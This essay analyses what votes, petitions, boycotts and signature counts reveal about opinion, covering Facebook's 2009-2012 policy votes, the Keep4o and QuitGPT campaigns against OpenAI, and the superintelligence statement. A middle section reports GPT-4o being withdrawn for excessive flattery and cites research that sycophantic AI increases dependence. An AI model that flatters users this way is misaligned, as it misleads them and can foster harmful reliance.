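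## Facebook's votes on its own rules

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let users vote on changes to its terms of use and privacy policy. Unlike the British government, which never promised to follow the result of its consultation, Facebook said a result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In the third and last vote, 88% of voters opposed the company's proposed changes, one of which was to stop holding votes. Fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, so Facebook made the changes anyway.

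Low turnout doesn't usually cancel a public election. Less than three weeks before Facebook's December 2012 vote opened, about 15% of the electorate in England and Wales voted for the first police and crime commissioners, who took office as planned. Voters select themselves, much as people who sign a petition do, so anyone who accepts the result of a low-turnout election but discounts a petition needs to explain why.

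### How users could force a vote

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it keep material users had deleted, according to Computerworld's *In nod to users, Facebook opens vote on terms of service*. It withdrew the change after protests. Facebook (2009) then announced that users would comment and vote on a new set of documents. Later changes would also go to a vote if the "intensity of user interest", measured by the number of comments, justified one, but the company kept decisions about its products for itself.

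Under the resulting clause, which the law professor Jonathan Zittrain quotes in *E Pluribus Facebook* (openDemocracy), more than 7,000 comments on a proposal would trigger a vote. The result would be binding if more than 30% of active users voted, where active users were those who had visited the site in the past 30 days. A spokesman told Wong (*Digital Life*, 2009) that the company had chosen 30% because it didn't want a "vocal minority" to decide.

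Triggering a vote took 7,000 comments no matter how many users Facebook had, so it became easier as the site grew. But the result was binding only if 30% of active users voted, and that turnout became harder to reach. It meant 52.5 million people in March 2009, when Facebook had 175 million active users, and more than 300 million by the end of 2012.

The number of comments is also a weak measure of how strongly people feel, because pasting one takes seconds. Even so, only two of the 11 proposals that needed comments got enough, according to *A Democracy called Facebook?* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos. The first was a new privacy policy in 2012. The campaign group Europe v. Facebook generated 30,000 comments on the German version, and the English version drew another 10,500, as EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) reports. The second, the proposal to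 end the votes, attracted more than 20,000 comments, according to The Daily Dot.

### Three results

ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) gives the preliminary result of the first vote. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's statement on the second vote. Facebook's head of communications and policy announced the third in *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012).

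| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Votes needed for each one cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | more than 600,000 | about 200 million | 0.3% | about 100 | 74% for the new documents |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | more than 900 million | 0.04% | about 790 | 87% for the existing documents |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | more than 1 billion | 0.07% | about 450 | 88% for the existing documents |

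The 2009 vote also fell far short of the threshold, but Facebook treated the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Voters had backed the company's own proposal. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that Facebook would lower the threshold for future votes, but it was still 30% in 2012. The company's documents took effect after all three votes, whichever way people had voted. Facebook broke no rule, because a result below the threshold was only advisory. But a vote has no influence on a company that follows the result when it agrees and cites low turnout when it doesn't.

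The privacy group EPIC headlined its report on the last vote *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), although its text correctly gives 88% as a share of voters. One user, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Facebook vote results*, argued that more than 650,000 votes were far more than needed to know what the whole population wanted, because pollsters manage with about 3,000 responses. That would be true if the voters were a random sample. But even evenly split users would have produced the December result if about 12 in every 10,000 opponents and fewer than 2 in every 10,000 supporters had voted.

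The turnout rule made a difference like that likely. People who liked the new documents had no reason to vote, because they would get them if turnout stayed low, and every vote in favour would have moved turnout slightly closer to the threshold. Italy has the same problem with referendums to repeal a law, which are valid only if more than half of the electorate votes. Opponents of a proposal often urge people to stay at home. In 1999 a change to the electoral system won 91% of the vote but failed because turnout was 49.6%.

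In Italy, at least, the existing law stands when turnout is too low. At Facebook, low turnout meant the company could replace the existing documents, so users who wanted no change had to find 300 million voters. If the rule had instead blocked a proposal once a set number of users voted against it, supporters could have voted in favour without helping opponents reach the threshold.

Voters also had to accept or reject each package whole. The December package would end the votes, let Facebook share data with affiliates such as Instagram, and loosen the limits on who could message whom, as Guynn (2012) explains in *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote*. Most of the comments beforehand were about the voting, according to *Responding to Your Feedback* (Schrage, 2012), so ending the votes was probably the main objection. But the 88% vote against the package doesn't show how many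 people objected to sharing data with Instagram.

### Whether anyone could have met the threshold

In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Schrage argued that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded quantity of comments over quality. By then, Facebook also had more than a billion users and, as a newly public company, answered to regulators around the world.

The complaint about comments was reasonable. Engelmann and colleagues examined 5,269 comments from the weeks around the last vote and found many copies of the same texts, some of which claimed to forbid Facebook to use the writer's data. But this was a reason to change what triggered a vote, which the company could have done without abolishing voting. Regulators are only a partial substitute for the vote, because the law they enforce permits many policies that users dislike.

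Facebook's best argument was that comments had achieved more than votes. After reading the comments and talking to regulators, Facebook clarified its proposal on sharing data with affiliates. No vote had ever stopped a change. As in the FCC's consultation, a specific objection could matter even if few people made it. But votes had achieved so little mainly because of the threshold Facebook itself had set.

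Critics said the turnout requirement for a binding vote was impossible to meet. BuzzFeed pointed out that it called for more than twice as many people as had just voted in the US presidential election. EPIC also objected to the one-week voting period, according to *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* (Weiss, 2012). Tech Policy Press later argued that the low bar for triggering a vote had made users think they had a real chance of changing policy.

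The other complaint was that Facebook had not told enough users about the votes. In June 2012 a critic told Computerwoche that only people who followed two of Facebook's own pages seemed to have heard about the vote. According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012), Schrage replied that the company had publicized it through news feeds and advertisements. For the December vote, Facebook emailed more than a billion users, according to a spokesperson quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Some people found the message in a spam folder after voting had closed. Another person, who had spent six days telling friends about the vote, wrote that over 99% of them had known nothing about it.

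Even very poor notice would not explain the whole shortfall. If only one user in 100 knew about the December vote, then about 7% of those who knew voted. If everyone had known and voted at that rate, the total would still have been less than a quarter of what the rule required.

Engelmann and colleagues criticise Facebook for not using the methods it had already tested on real elections. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million users with messages that encouraged them to vote. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) reports that this produced about 340,000 extra votes, almost exactly as many as Facebook's own ballot received in total in June 2012. At that rate, roughly 6 extra voters per 1,000 users, messages to a billion users would have added more than 5 million votes to the December ballot. That is eight times the actual total but less than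 2% of the number needed to reach the 30% turnout threshold.

An informal protest in 2009 had more effect than the vote of December 2012. EPIC recalls that Facebook withdrew its 2009 change after 150,000 users formed a group against it. Almost four times as many people voted against the 2012 changes, although they were a slightly smaller share of all users. By then Facebook could answer bad publicity by citing a rule about turnout, a defence it had lacked in 2009. Researchers quoted by ITPro had predicted something like this before the first vote closed, when they called the scheme "democracy theatre" meant to ward off criticism.

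### What elections have that petitions lack

A low-turnout election is a poor measure of what all adults want, and Meng's identity applies to it as to any other self-selected sample. But elections are held to decide who holds an office or whether a law passes, and people can accept the decision without believing that it reflects everyone's opinion. They usually give some combination of the reasons in this table.

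| Reason to accept the result | Public election | Facebook's votes | Open web petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a known electoral roll | Yes | A list of accounts | No |
| Everyone has an equal chance to take part | Mostly | In principle, but many may not have known | No, organisers mainly invite supporters |
| Each person has one vote | Yes | One per account | Depends on the site |
| The rule is fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
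| The result is binding | Usually | Only with 30% turnout | No |

Duplicate and false accounts made Facebook's electoral roll less reliable. In the summer of 2012 the company disclosed that it had about 83 million of them among its 955 million monthly users, according to The Register (2012). There is no sign that these accounts changed the result of a vote, but they outnumbered the December voters by more than 100 to one. If Facebook counted them as active users, they also raised the threshold by about 25 million votes.

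When everyone has an equal and easy chance to vote and knows that a majority of the votes cast will decide, those who don't vote leave the decision to those who do. They may still dislike the result, but they have less reason to call it unfair. People who don't sign a petition haven't left the decision to the signers, because they had no chance to vote against it. This is true even on the British Parliament's site, which publishes its thresholds.

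A binding result also affects who turns up, because people who would lose from a change have a reason to vote against it, whereas they have little reason to organise against a petition that a company will probably ignore. A promise to carry out the result can be enough, even without legal force. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was legally advisory, but the government had promised to carry out the result, and 72% of the electorate voted. Facebook users who did the arithmetic could see that their vote was very unlikely to bind the company.

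Elections are also held repeatedly, so people who regret not voting can vote next time. Facebook's last vote was on whether to keep holding votes, and under its rule they would end unless 300 million people took part. Many constitutions, by contrast, make it especially hard to abolish elections.

Facebook worried about a vocal minority, but the alternative was a decision by a few executives at a company where Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the shareholders' votes. Although the executives knew more about the business and were legally responsible for it, they were no more representative of users than the 668,872 people who voted. Low turnout was a good reason to doubt that the voters spoke for everyone, but it was not evidence that the other users agreed with the company. Facebook could have surveyed a random sample of users to find out what they wanted.

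### Whether the people who care should decide

The best defence of a low turnout is that many people stay away because they have little at stake. The political philosopher Ben Saunders has argued on similar grounds that high turnout isn't always desirable. If everyone had to vote, people with almost nothing at stake could outvote the few who would be seriously affected, like the illustrators in the copyright example. Voluntary voting gives more influence to people who care, without anyone having to measure how much they care. People who don't vote haven't been silenced if they were free to do so.

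This works only if people stay away because they don't mind. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the American political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady say that people also stay out of politics because they can't take part or because nobody asked them. Both reasons probably lowered turnout in Facebook's votes. In 2009, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, it took an hour just to work out how the two sets of documents differed. Willingness to do that depends on free time and confidence with legal language as well as on how much a person cares.

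*The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), by the same three researchers, shows that Americans with more education and income are more active in almost every form of politics, and that the internet has not removed the gap. Voting is less unequal than most other forms, partly because nobody can cast more than one ballot, while a rich person can give a thousand times as much to a campaign as a poor person. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give more weight to participation that takes effort, because people with little time or education are less likely to write a long, careful letter.

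*Voice and Equality* also found that active and inactive citizens gave fairly similar answers to general policy questions, but differed more in their circumstances and needs. People on welfare benefits, for example, were less likely to be active. A low-turnout vote may therefore reflect the majority's view and still leave officials unaware of a serious problem. Similarly, an AI lab could learn what most people think about refusals from its most vocal users, but hear nothing from people whose language its model handles badly.

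A lab could avoid some of Facebook's mistakes by announcing its vote inside the chatbot, letting people decide each change separately, and promising to follow the majority without setting an unreachable threshold. People who don't use the product would still have no vote, even if the decision affected them. The lab would also still choose the question. Zittrain compared this to letting children choose between red and green pyjamas but not when they go to bed.

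## The Keep4o and QuitGPT campaigns against OpenAI

Unlike Facebook's users, who had a vote, people who use ChatGPT can only complain or leave when OpenAI replaces a model or signs a contract. Two campaigns organised users to do this in 2025 and 2026. Keep4o asked OpenAI to keep offering the model GPT-4o, and QuitGPT asked people to cancel their subscriptions in protest at the company's political and military ties.

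### Two removals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Protests began within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised to monitor how many people used the model when deciding when to retire it.

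That promise tied GPT-4o's future to its usage, and in January 2026 OpenAI justified retiring the model by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It added that complaints from August had shaped its newer models, which let people choose a warmer or friendlier tone. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, despite the petition with 21,900 signatures.

### How many people 0.1% is

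OpenAI gave a percentage without a total, so the number of people it represents is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez assumes 100 million daily users, which would make it 100,000 people. That assumption looks too low. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months* cites OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and probably more than one in nine of them opened ChatGPT on a given day. Outside estimates of the mobile app's daily users range from 250.5 million, in ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*, to more than 400 million, which Aigazine takes from the analytics company Sensor Tower. Some people use only the website, so a total of 500 million daily users is possible.

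| Daily users of ChatGPT | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of 50 million subscribers | Petition signatures per 100 of these people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.2% | 22 |
| 500 million | 500,000 | 1% | 4 |

Subscribers are the better comparison because free users could not select GPT-4o after August 2025. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers, about one for every 18 weekly users. If 500,000 of them chose GPT-4o on a typical day, that was 1% of all subscribers, ten times the published figure, and a larger share of the subscribers who used ChatGPT that day. (If OpenAI had counted only subscribers to begin with, 0.1% would be roughly 50,000 people at most.)

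A daily figure also doesn't show how many different people used the model. If 100,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, the week's users could have been the same 100,000 people every day, or 700,000 people who each used it once.

OpenAI's own decisions also affected the figure. Subscribers had to override a default to use GPT-4o, and from September 2025 ChatGPT could also switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected, as Wu recounts. People who valued GPT-4o for those conversations had less reason to select it. How much this reduced usage is unknown, but a company that uses daily choices as its test should at least keep the conditions of those choices constant during the test.

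The 0.1% figure shows, as the petition cannot, that nearly everyone was using a different model on any given day and so would lose nothing immediately when GPT-4o was retired. A company can fairly consider that when deciding how to use its staff's time and computing power. But the figure doesn't measure how much GPT-4o mattered to the people who used it. Similarly, very few bus passengers need the wheelchair ramp on a given day, and a bus company couldn't learn how much the ramp matters to them by counting how often the driver lowers it.

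### How few people wrote the posts

Keep4o was far more visible on the social network X than on any petition site, and two studies of #keep4o posts make it possible to estimate how many people wrote them.

The first, Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, covers nine days in August 2025. It includes every English-language post and reply that X's search tool returned, 1,482 in total from 381 accounts. Just over half of the accounts (208) posted only once. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 posts, twice as many as those 208 combined, and one account posted 79 times. Someone scrolling through the hashtag would have seen each of the ten, on average, about 42 times as often as a person who posted once.

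Wu's study is much larger. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each, and averaged 257 a day over the eight months. The number of accounts equals 0.0007% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The posts had 58 million views in total, but only about 945 each, and the same few thousand followers could account for much of the total.

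None of this means the movement was fake. Upset people post a lot, and someone who writes 79 posts in nine days evidently cares, unless the account is automated (Lai didn't remove automated accounts). But those 79 posts represent at most one person who wants GPT-4o back. A lab that tracks complaints by counting posts would mostly measure the moods of its most persistent users, so it should also count accounts, and preferably people.

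The same problem affects the figures on why people wanted the model. In Lai's study, two researchers read all the posts and found emotional attachment in about 27% of them, reliance on the model for work or creative projects in 13%, and both in 6%. The 27% figure doesn't measure how many people felt attached, because the ten most active accounts could have written all 402 of those posts, though they almost certainly didn't.

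Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into categories Wu had defined. About 40% of the posts with a clear meaning gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could count under two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
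| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

The exact percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons with one human reader on 200 posts. Agreement was reasonable for single reasons but weaker for combinations. Wu also warns that people who post under a campaign's hashtag can't represent everyone who used GPT-4o.

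The content of the complaints is more useful than their frequency, because OpenAI could act on much of it without keeping GPT-4o permanently. Users asked the company to explain itself and take responsibility for its decisions in 12,748 posts, compared with 11,613 posts asking for access to the model. They objected to interventions such as switching models mid-conversation in another 5,746, and wanted a fairer transition, for instance with more notice, in 3,203. A company can announce when it switches models, or give people a few months to move their work, regardless of how many people ask.

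Lai's results suggest that taking away the choice was a grievance in itself. Of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% contained demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of other posts. Only 31 posts used such language, so the size of the difference is unreliable. Still, the pattern fits the complaint of one user, who wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to".

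### When the product shapes the preference

GPT-4o's warmth also worried people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal, which had weakened a check on flattery. Users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. Ratings that users volunteered had therefore helped produce a model that OpenAI soon judged to be worse.

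Experimental evidence suggests that people can like flattery that does them no good. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, involving 1,604 people. Those who received flattering answers became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. Short experiments can't show what months of conversation do to someone, but these results make it risky to treat satisfaction with a flattering model as proof that it helps.

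The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and other families have since brought similar cases. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Wu, the company has also listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the ways GPT-5 improves on GPT-4o.

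Other users credited GPT-4o with getting them through anxiety and depression. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising their social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also thought that some users might grieve over losing it as they would over a friend. Neither the lawsuits nor the testimonials show how common harm or benefit was, because the people whom the model harmed most are unlikely to have joined a campaign to save it, and people who were mildly better off had little reason to speak to a lawyer.

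One could argue that OpenAI should give users' attachment less weight because its own product created it. Otherwise a company could design a chatbot to make people dependent and then cite their devotion as a reason to keep selling it. Philosophers have a related worry about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what is available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Keep4o is closer to the reverse case, in which people come to want something after someone makes it available to them.

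But hardly any preference would count if outside influence disqualified it. People learn to love a newspaper by reading it, and few people would say their disappointment is unimportant when it closes. The distress of losing GPT-4o was real, whatever caused the attachment. Lai also argues that a company that cultivates a companion-like personality takes on obligations about how the relationship ends. On that view, OpenAI owes these users more because it helped create the attachment.

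The weight this preference deserves depends on the decision. Attachment is strong evidence that a sudden removal will hurt people, which bears on how much notice and support they should get, but it is weaker evidence that another year with the model would be good for them. To find out, OpenAI could ask former users some months after the retirement whether they still want the model, or randomly assign willing users to warmer or more neutral versions and track their wellbeing. The preference should count for much more if it persists after people have spent time away from the model and learned about the risks.

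OpenAI would also have to apply the same standard to preferences that suit it. It justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that nearly all usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, but it had made GPT-5.2 the default. If a product's design can create attachment to GPT-4o, it can also create an apparent preference for GPT-5.2.

### What QuitGPT counted

QuitGPT began in early February 2026 as a protest against OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration, after news of a large political donation by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It grew much faster at the end of the month, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon and its rival Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

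QuitGPT's totals rose quickly, but they didn't all count the same thing. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder’s shocking donation* gives an early count of 17,000 sign-ups and 1.3 million likes on Instagram. By the time of Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, the campaign claimed on its website that 700,000 people had committed to the boycott, though the number who had signed up was in the tens of thousands. Farrant (2026), in *Cancel ChatGPT*, reports a claim of more than 1.5 million on 2 March. The figure soon reached 2.5 million, which included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

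TechRounder traced the 2.5 million figure to a banner on the campaign's website, where the organisers described it as an estimate based on website signatures, social media shares and app usage data. Someone who signed, shared a post and deleted the app could appear in all three sources, and someone who only shared a post may never have used ChatGPT. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that only one of the several boxes on the sign-up form was for cancelling, and that ticking any of them seemed to add to the total.

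As the figures spread, some people dropped the qualifications. TechRounder's *ChatGPT Plus cancellations and account deletions after the Pentagon deal* quotes reports that OpenAI had lost "1.5 million subscribers in under 48 hours", a figure nobody had verified.

The organisers later gave a much smaller figure for cancellations. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, they claimed that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and the petition, but estimated that the campaign had caused just over 200,000 cancellations, fewer than one for every 20 participants. To their credit, they published the smaller number, although the website of their next campaign, QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, says that the boycott inspired "millions of people to delete ChatGPT". Both statements could be true if most of those people used the free version, but share counts can't establish whether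 they did.

If all 200,000 had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $4 million a month. That is a large loss for a volunteer campaign to cause, but those 200,000 people would have made up about 0.4% of OpenAI's consumer subscribers.

### What outside data can confirm

The app-tracking company Sensor Tower estimates that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February, to about four times the previous day's number (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Over four days, uninstalls averaged three times the normal level, so the extra uninstalls equalled about eight ordinary days' worth. One-star reviews rose even more steeply.

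The effect on use was far smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday of the announcement and by another 5% on Sunday, but Sensor Tower put them only 2% below the previous week. Part of Saturday's fall was probably the usual weekend lull. A rise in uninstalls can look enormous as a percentage when very few people delete the app on a normal day.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store. The ranking mostly reflects recent downloads. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users.

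Later figures are harder to attribute to the boycott. Sensor Tower data reported by Futurism show uninstalls 413% higher in March and 132% higher in April than a year before, but many more people had the app by then, and downloads were still up 14%. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps fell to 38.7% in March. This was the fourth monthly fall in a row, so the decline started before QuitGPT existed. Claude's gains also had other causes. Card payments by about 28 million Americans, cited in EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, suggest that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. The steepest rise came between late January and the end of February, and EMARKETER gives new products and marketing as reasons alongside the Pentagon dispute.

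The best evidence on paying customers comes from email receipts. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 40,857 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 80.4% of them were still paying for ChatGPT. Of another 2,439 people who had been paying for both, 72.5% were still paying for ChatGPT, and those who dropped one service were about five times as likely to keep Claude as ChatGPT. YipitData cautions that it may have missed some cancellations and that paying for Claude did not necessarily cause people to leave ChatGPT.

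These results also explain why nobody outside OpenAI can check the organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations. If about a fifth of subscribers leave within six months, a service with 50 million of them loses nearly 10 million, and 200,000 would be only 2% of that. To detect such a small effect, a researcher would need to know how many people would have left without the boycott. Some of those who told the organisers they had cancelled would presumably have done so anyway.

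OpenAI kept growing, and CTV News reports that it later passed 1 billion active users. It reached that number later in the year than it had expected, which American media attributed to competition. But within days of the Pentagon announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" it and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The boycott may have contributed to this concession, but so may bad publicity and criticism from others, which OpenAI would have faced anyway.

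### Why a cancellation tells more than a click

Economists and political scientists have a theory of when protest should change a decision-maker's mind. It starts from the premise that an action shows strong feeling only if people who care just a little would not take it.

Suppose a lab retires a model and 100,000 subscribers dislike the decision, but the lab doesn't know how many of them care deeply. Each subscriber had been getting $10 a month more in value from the service than it costs. Losing the model lowers that monthly value by $1 for those who mildly dislike the change and by $30 for those who care deeply. The first group is still $9 better off staying, while the second would be $20 worse off, so only the second group cancels. Signing a petition takes a few seconds, so everyone who dislikes the change signs.

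| | If few care deeply | If many care deeply |
|---|---|---|
| People who mildly dislike the change | 99,000 | 80,000 |
| People who care deeply | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Petition signatures | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cancelled subscriptions | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The lab can tell how deeply people care from the cancellations, but not from the petition, which gets the same result whether they care a little or a lot.

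Real campaigns are less tidy, because publicity and luck affect every count. The lab can allow for this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds after the count = odds before × (chance of such a count if many care deeply ÷ chance of such a count if few do).

Suppose the lab starts with even odds that many people care deeply rather than few. It estimates that a petition would pass 20,000 signatures with a probability of 90% if many care deeply and 80% if few do, since organisers will keep recruiting until they reach that number. If the petition succeeds, the odds become 9 to 8, which raises the probability that many care deeply from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose that 20,000 extra cancellations have a probability of 60% if many care deeply and 5% if few do. If they happen, again starting from even odds, the odds become 12 to 1, or 92%.

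The rule also applies to campaigns that fail. If the petition doesn't reach 20,000, the relevant probabilities are 10% and 20%, and the lab's estimate falls to 33%. Because the lab expected the petition to succeed in either case, failure would change its estimate more than success would.

A lab therefore learns something new from a count only if it would have expected a different count had people felt differently. How much it learns also depends on what it already knows. OpenAI can see its own cancellations, so a campaign that announces 200,000 of them can add only people's reasons for cancelling or a warning about who may leave next.

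*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) applies this kind of reasoning to mass protest. In the model, each citizen knows a little about how well the present policy is working, and protesting takes time or money. Moderates protest only if their own experience has been bad enough, so a leader can learn from their turnout. People with extreme views protest whatever their experience, so a sensible leader subtracts them from the total and changes policy only if the remaining number is large enough.

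In the QuitGPT campaign, a cancellation by a long-standing critic of OpenAI is weaker evidence of what the public wants than one by a satisfied customer. The campaign's broad coalition made it more powerful but also made the total number of participants harder to interpret, since some would have supported a boycott of OpenAI over almost anything.

Marco Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, shows that the number of signatures on a petition may reveal nothing, however many people sign, if the signers want something too different from what the decision-maker wants or if each of them knows too little. Suppose GPT-4o's fans would want to keep it unless they were 90% sure that it harmed its users, while OpenAI would retire it at 50%. A fan whose bad experience raises their estimate of the probability of harm from 50% to 60% still signs, and so does a fan who has had only good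 experiences. A million signatures would then contain no information about harm, even though the signers together knew a great deal. OpenAI would learn more by asking them what had happened.

Cost is also an imperfect measure of how strongly people feel. Twenty dollars means more to a student than to a lawyer, and a free user has no subscription to cancel. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether leaving the free version might help OpenAI by saving it computing costs. Cancelling is also easier when there is a good substitute, and Claude had recently added a way to import a user's saved history from other chatbots. Finally, anyone can tick a box that says "I cancelled", so a campaign's website can't be used to distinguish people who ended a subscription from people who only claim they did, though OpenAI could check its accounts.

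### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways customers can respond when a company gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is hard to ignore because the company loses money, but the company doesn't learn from it what went wrong. Customers who complain can explain the problem, but a company can ignore them more safely if they will never leave. Loyalty makes customers stay and complain for longer before they give up.

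QuitGPT relied on exit, so it had trouble sending a precise message. A cancellation in March 2026 could have been about the Pentagon or Brockman's donation, or the customer could have just preferred Claude. Some people combined exit with voice by giving their reason in OpenAI's cancellation survey.

Keep4o relied on protest rather than on users leaving, partly because its supporters had nowhere to go. Lai found few posts about moving to another service and suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. Neither a rival nor a newer OpenAI model could offer that companion. In Wu's larger study, only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives.

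This limits what OpenAI could infer from cancellations between August 2025 and February 2026. Subscribers who loved GPT-4o had to keep paying to use it, so those with the strongest feelings may have been among the least likely to leave. In the example with 100,000 subscribers, people who cared deeply cancelled because they had already lost the model. While it was still available, few might have cancelled even if their feelings were very strong.

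OpenAI could have measured those feelings by charging extra for GPT-4o, but that would have favoured richer users and let the company profit from any dependence it had created. The model's retirement offered a better test, because after 13 February subscribers who had often chosen GPT-4o no longer had it as a reason to stay. Only OpenAI has the records to compare their cancellation rate over the following months with that of other subscribers who had used ChatGPT as much and paid for as long.

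## Petitions to stop superintelligence and the AI employees' letter

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task, have relied mostly on collecting signatures. They have no subscription to cancel, as ChatGPT users do when they dislike what OpenAI does with it. A statement from October 2025 has more than 130,000 signatures, and a broader petition launched in 2026 has a goal of a million. Employees of the AI labs published their own letter in July 2026. It has fewer than 1,400 signatures but is more informative in some ways, because the signers belong to a small, known population and have inside knowledge of the technology.

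### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

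Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported that the statement had more than 29,000 signatures within days. The Future of Life Institute gave a total of almost 65,000 in its newsletter that month, nearly half of the 134,015 it has since shown in its list of open letters.

The Future of Life Institute says it puts every published signature through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared support. These checks are stricter than the FCC's were, but anyone in the world may sign, so the total doesn't measure support in any particular population. An earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 signatures that another campaign group, Ekō, had collected for the same petition. Anyone who signed on both sites would be counted twice unless the two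 groups compared their lists.

The institute's stated aim was to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too. If 50 researchers at a conference all think the race is dangerous, but each expects the others to find that view ridiculous, they may all keep quiet. They could learn from an anonymous poll that others agree, but a list with 20 of their names would also show who is willing to defend the view in public, so the names matter more than the total for this purpose.

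The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a similar statement in 2023, counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the petition's signatories. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. Even a few such names show that opposition isn't confined to one political camp.

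Expert signatures are also good evidence on the first of the statement's two conditions, broad scientific consensus. Even though the signers selected themselves, their names show that this condition is not yet met, because a broad consensus can't exist while many leading scientists dissent. The signatures don't show that most scientists want a prohibition. The second condition, public buy-in, depends on what share of the public agrees, which no list of volunteers can establish.

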